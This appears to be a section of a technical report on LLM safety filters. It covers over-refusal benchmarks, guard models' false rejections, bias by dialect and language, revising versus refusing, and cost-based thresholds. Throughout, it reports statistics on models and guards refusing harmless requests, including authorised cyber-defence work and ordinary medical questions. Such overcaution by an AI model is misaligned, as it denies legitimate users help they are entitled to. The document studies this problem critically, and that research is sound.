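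Later studies suggest that this trade-off can be avoided. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and these refusals did not correlate significantly with safety violations. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that a model can refuse more of the dangerous biology questions without refusing more of the harmless ones. For a single evaluator with fixed scores, however, a stricter threshold can never lower b.

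A guard's error rate can vary especially widely between datasets of harmless prompts. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 5,711 harmless prompts, some with typos or requests that a model cannot fulfil. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each guard rejected.

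| Guard | *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* | NotInject, three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 35.7% | 2.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 7.9% | 10.6% |

Granite Guardian looks best on one test and worst on the other. It rejected 1.8% of the NotInject prompts that contained only one trigger word, so it seems to react to the number of suspicious words. The results for ShieldGemma also conflict. *TRACE* found that it blocked safe content far more often than it missed unsafe content, whereas in BELLS-O the 2-billion-parameter version rejected no harmless outputs. Different thresholds might explain the conflict.

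The way researchers build a benchmark can also hide systematic rejections. For *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated 39,886 prompts meant to be harmless health questions and kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven guard models classified as harmless. This filter removes some harmful prompts, but also any harmless ones that most of the guards wrongly reject. Guards tested on such a benchmark therefore probably appear to reject fewer harmless prompts than they really do. *OR-Bench* also used a panel of automated moderators.

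Difficult subsets create the opposite bias: they can overstate how often a model refuses ordinary questions. The hardest 1,000 prompts in *Health-ORSC-Bench* are ones that at least 10 of 30 models refused, and GPT-5 refused 66.8% of them. The later GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the more ordinary medical questions in *HealMed* (2026).

These benchmarks also treat every prompt separately, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out. They measure how often a model refuses, but not whether a small change in wording would have produced an answer. This matters because users can get around an unstable refusal by rephrasing, but may have no way around one that depends on the topic.

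### Safety Game on everyday prompts

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, to test whether Safety Game loses harmless answers. Half were plainly harmless, such as requests for summaries or code, and half were borderline questions about medicine, finance, security and law. GPT-OSS-20B wrote four candidate answers per prompt under different instructions, ranging from "maximally detailed" to "safety first".

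| Selection rule | Fallbacks, out of 100 | Win rate, harmless half | Win rate, borderline half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N on helpfulness | 0 | 97% | 98% |
| Filter at 0.1, then rank | 0 | 95% | 96% |
| Safety Game, T = −2 | 3 | 93% | 97% |

The win rate is how often a language-model judge preferred the selected answer to AlpacaEval's reference answer.

A test this small can rule out a disastrous loss but can't rank the three rules. Three fallbacks in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and zero fallbacks are compatible with a rate of up to 3.6%. If Safety Game and another rule were equally likely to fall back, three fallbacks would all come from the same rule a quarter of the time. The gap of four percentage points on the harmless half is a difference of two prompts.

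The filter also had almost nothing to reject, because Llama Guard's risk scores were mostly between 0.001 and 0.04, well below the threshold of 0.1. The test therefore doesn't show what happens on topics to which Llama Guard gives high risk scores. And since every rule beat the reference answers at least 93% of the time, the win rate was too close to its maximum to show much about lost detail.

The budget may explain the three fallbacks. On the logarithmic scale, T = −2 requires the chosen mixture to look about seven times less risky than the refusal. Safety Game can therefore refuse a harmless request even when every candidate looks safe, because the refusal looks just as safe. In the TruthfulQA follow-up, the smallest model wasn't the only one with frequent fallbacks, since the version with a linear penalty returned the fallback on 17% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

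*HE-Guardrail* (2026) tests Llama Guard by itself on a larger sample. Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 AlpacaEval prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 *OR-Bench* prompts (2.2%). At a rate of 1.4%, about half of 50-prompt samples would contain no rejections. The test covered prompts, not answers, so it doesn't measure b for a system that checks outputs. Two other detectors rejected at most 0.2% of either set, but they also missed more attacks.

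### Which users lose the most

The topics with the most over-refusal vary by model. On the hard prompts in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74% of those about biological or chemical harm and 22% of those about medical misinformation. Gemini 3 Pro refused 21% and 62%, respectively. An operator who uses a prompted language model as evaluator should therefore check each topic separately, because the overall average could hide a high refusal rate on one topic.

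Over-filtering especially affects people whose work involves dangerous subjects. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition for students. Stating that the work was authorised did not reliably reduce refusals and may have increased them. A system that can't verify the claim has some reason to discount it, since an attacker can write the same sentence, but this means legitimate defenders can't rely on explaining their purpose to get help.

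In biology, refusing harmless requests doesn't reliably protect against dangerous ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on routine research and on concealed threats. Refusals depended on the wording of the request, so a suspicious keyword could lead to the refusal of a routine task, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file went unnoticed.

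Dialect can also affect the evaluator's decision. *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated prompts for image generators into several English dialects and ran them through text safety filters. Some dialects changed the filters' error rates substantially, while adding a comparable level of typos to the original prompts as a control hardly changed them. Indian English had almost no effect, so the cause isn't simply that the text differs from standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, even when it doesn't mention race.

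Ranking outputs by helpfulness after the safety filter can also exclude harmless ones. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less on African American Language than on White Mainstream English, and often gave it lower scores. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a small penalty can exclude the dialect almost entirely. If half of the model's outputs used the dialect and the reward model scored all of them slightly below the others, best-of-8 would return one only when all eight candidates used it, about 0.4% of the time.

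Refusals also varied by language in *HealMed*, though they were rare. GPT-4o refused none of 400 medical questions in English, six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2%) in Zulu. Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any of the nine languages.

Words that merely name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", might also trigger rejections. NotInject's results make this plausible, but it doesn't test this because its trigger words relate to prompt injection. An operator can test it by changing only the identity word in harmless prompts and comparing the rejection rates.

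### Does revising lose less than refusing?

A revised answer usually contains more than a refusal, so revising should lose less harmless output. The best evidence that people prefer such answers comes from research on training rather than revision. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained one model to give as much help as it safely could and another to either comply or refuse. Human reviewers rated the first model's safety at 0.90 and the second's at 0.87. They also found the first more helpful, and clearly preferred it when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. This shows that a safe partial answer can be better than a refusal, but not that a revision loop will produce one.

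*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* comes closer to revision at inference time. When its guard flags a request, the system adds the guard's explanation to the prompt instead of refusing, and the model answers with this advice. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues claim that this substantially reduces over-refusal, but their evidence is two example prompts, and they don't report a refusal rate before and after.

With advice from the trained guard, GPT-4o-mini's answers to harmless prompts containing typos and other noise beat its original answers 63% of the time and lost 34% of the time. With advice from GPT-4o, its answers won 39% of the time and lost 59%. Poor advice can therefore make harmless answers worse even though the system never refuses. These comparisons didn't measure safety, so they can't show the combined effect on safety and answer quality.

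The SENTINEL and SCOUT experiments on agents measured both safety and task success, but neither compared revision with refusal on harmless requests that an evaluator had wrongly rejected.

After a false rejection, drawing a new answer may lose less useful content than revising the rejected one. A new answer has the usual amount of detail, but revision tends to change something that wasn't wrong. If the evaluator flags a correct dose limit, for example, the revision can pass by deleting the limit. Redrawing helps only when rejections are random, though. If the evaluator rejects answers because of their topic, a new one will probably fail too, and a different evaluator or a second model is a better remedy.

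To measure the loss from revision, researchers could take harmless drafts that the evaluator rejected and have people compare the safety and usefulness of each draft, its revision, a newly sampled output and a refusal. *Health-ORSC-Bench* uses a suitable measure, the *safe completion rate*, which counts an answer only if it acknowledges the risks and provides substantial, accurate information.

### Setting the threshold by cost

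Whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often harmful requests occur.

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, the guard missed 2.2% of harmful prompts and rejected 31.0% of harmless ones after its first stage of training. The final version missed 14.1% and rejected 4.9%. The two versions differ in training, but an operator can compare them like a strict and a lenient threshold. The table shows the effect of using the strict version instead of the lenient one for 100,000 requests.

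| Harmful share of requests | Additional harmful requests stopped | Additional harmless requests rejected | Harmless rejections per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,183 | 23,500 | 20 |
| 1% | 118 | 25,800 | 220 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 26,100 | 2,200 |

Suppose the operator considers one missed harmful request as bad as 100 rejected harmless ones. The strict version is then better if 10% of requests are harmful, and the lenient one is better if 1% or fewer are. If a miss were as bad as 10,000 rejections, which might be reasonable for requests about weapons capable of mass casualties, the strict version would be better in all three cases.

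The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single evaluator. Let p be the probability that an output is unsafe, A the cost of returning an unsafe output and B the cost of rejecting a harmless one. Returning the output has an expected cost of pA, and rejecting it costs (1 − p)B. The system should therefore reject when

p > B/(A + B)

With A = 100B, it should reject anything with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe.

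An evaluator's score equals p only if its calibration data contained the same share of unsafe outputs as real traffic. Otherwise, the operator has to adjust the threshold to correct for the difference. If half of the calibration examples were unsafe and A = 100B, the right threshold on the score is 0.08 when 10% of real outputs are unsafe, 0.50 when 1% are, and 0.91 when 0.1% are. A default threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only for particular combinations of costs and rates of unsafe output.

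With several draws, the operator should judge the filter by the error rates of the whole system, because extra draws let some harmless requests get an answer after a false rejection but also give unsafe outputs more chances to pass. The operator can use a stricter threshold if rejections of harmless outputs are mostly random, since a false rejection then usually requires only another draw. If rejections depend on the topic, a stricter threshold mainly denies answers to the same users repeatedly.
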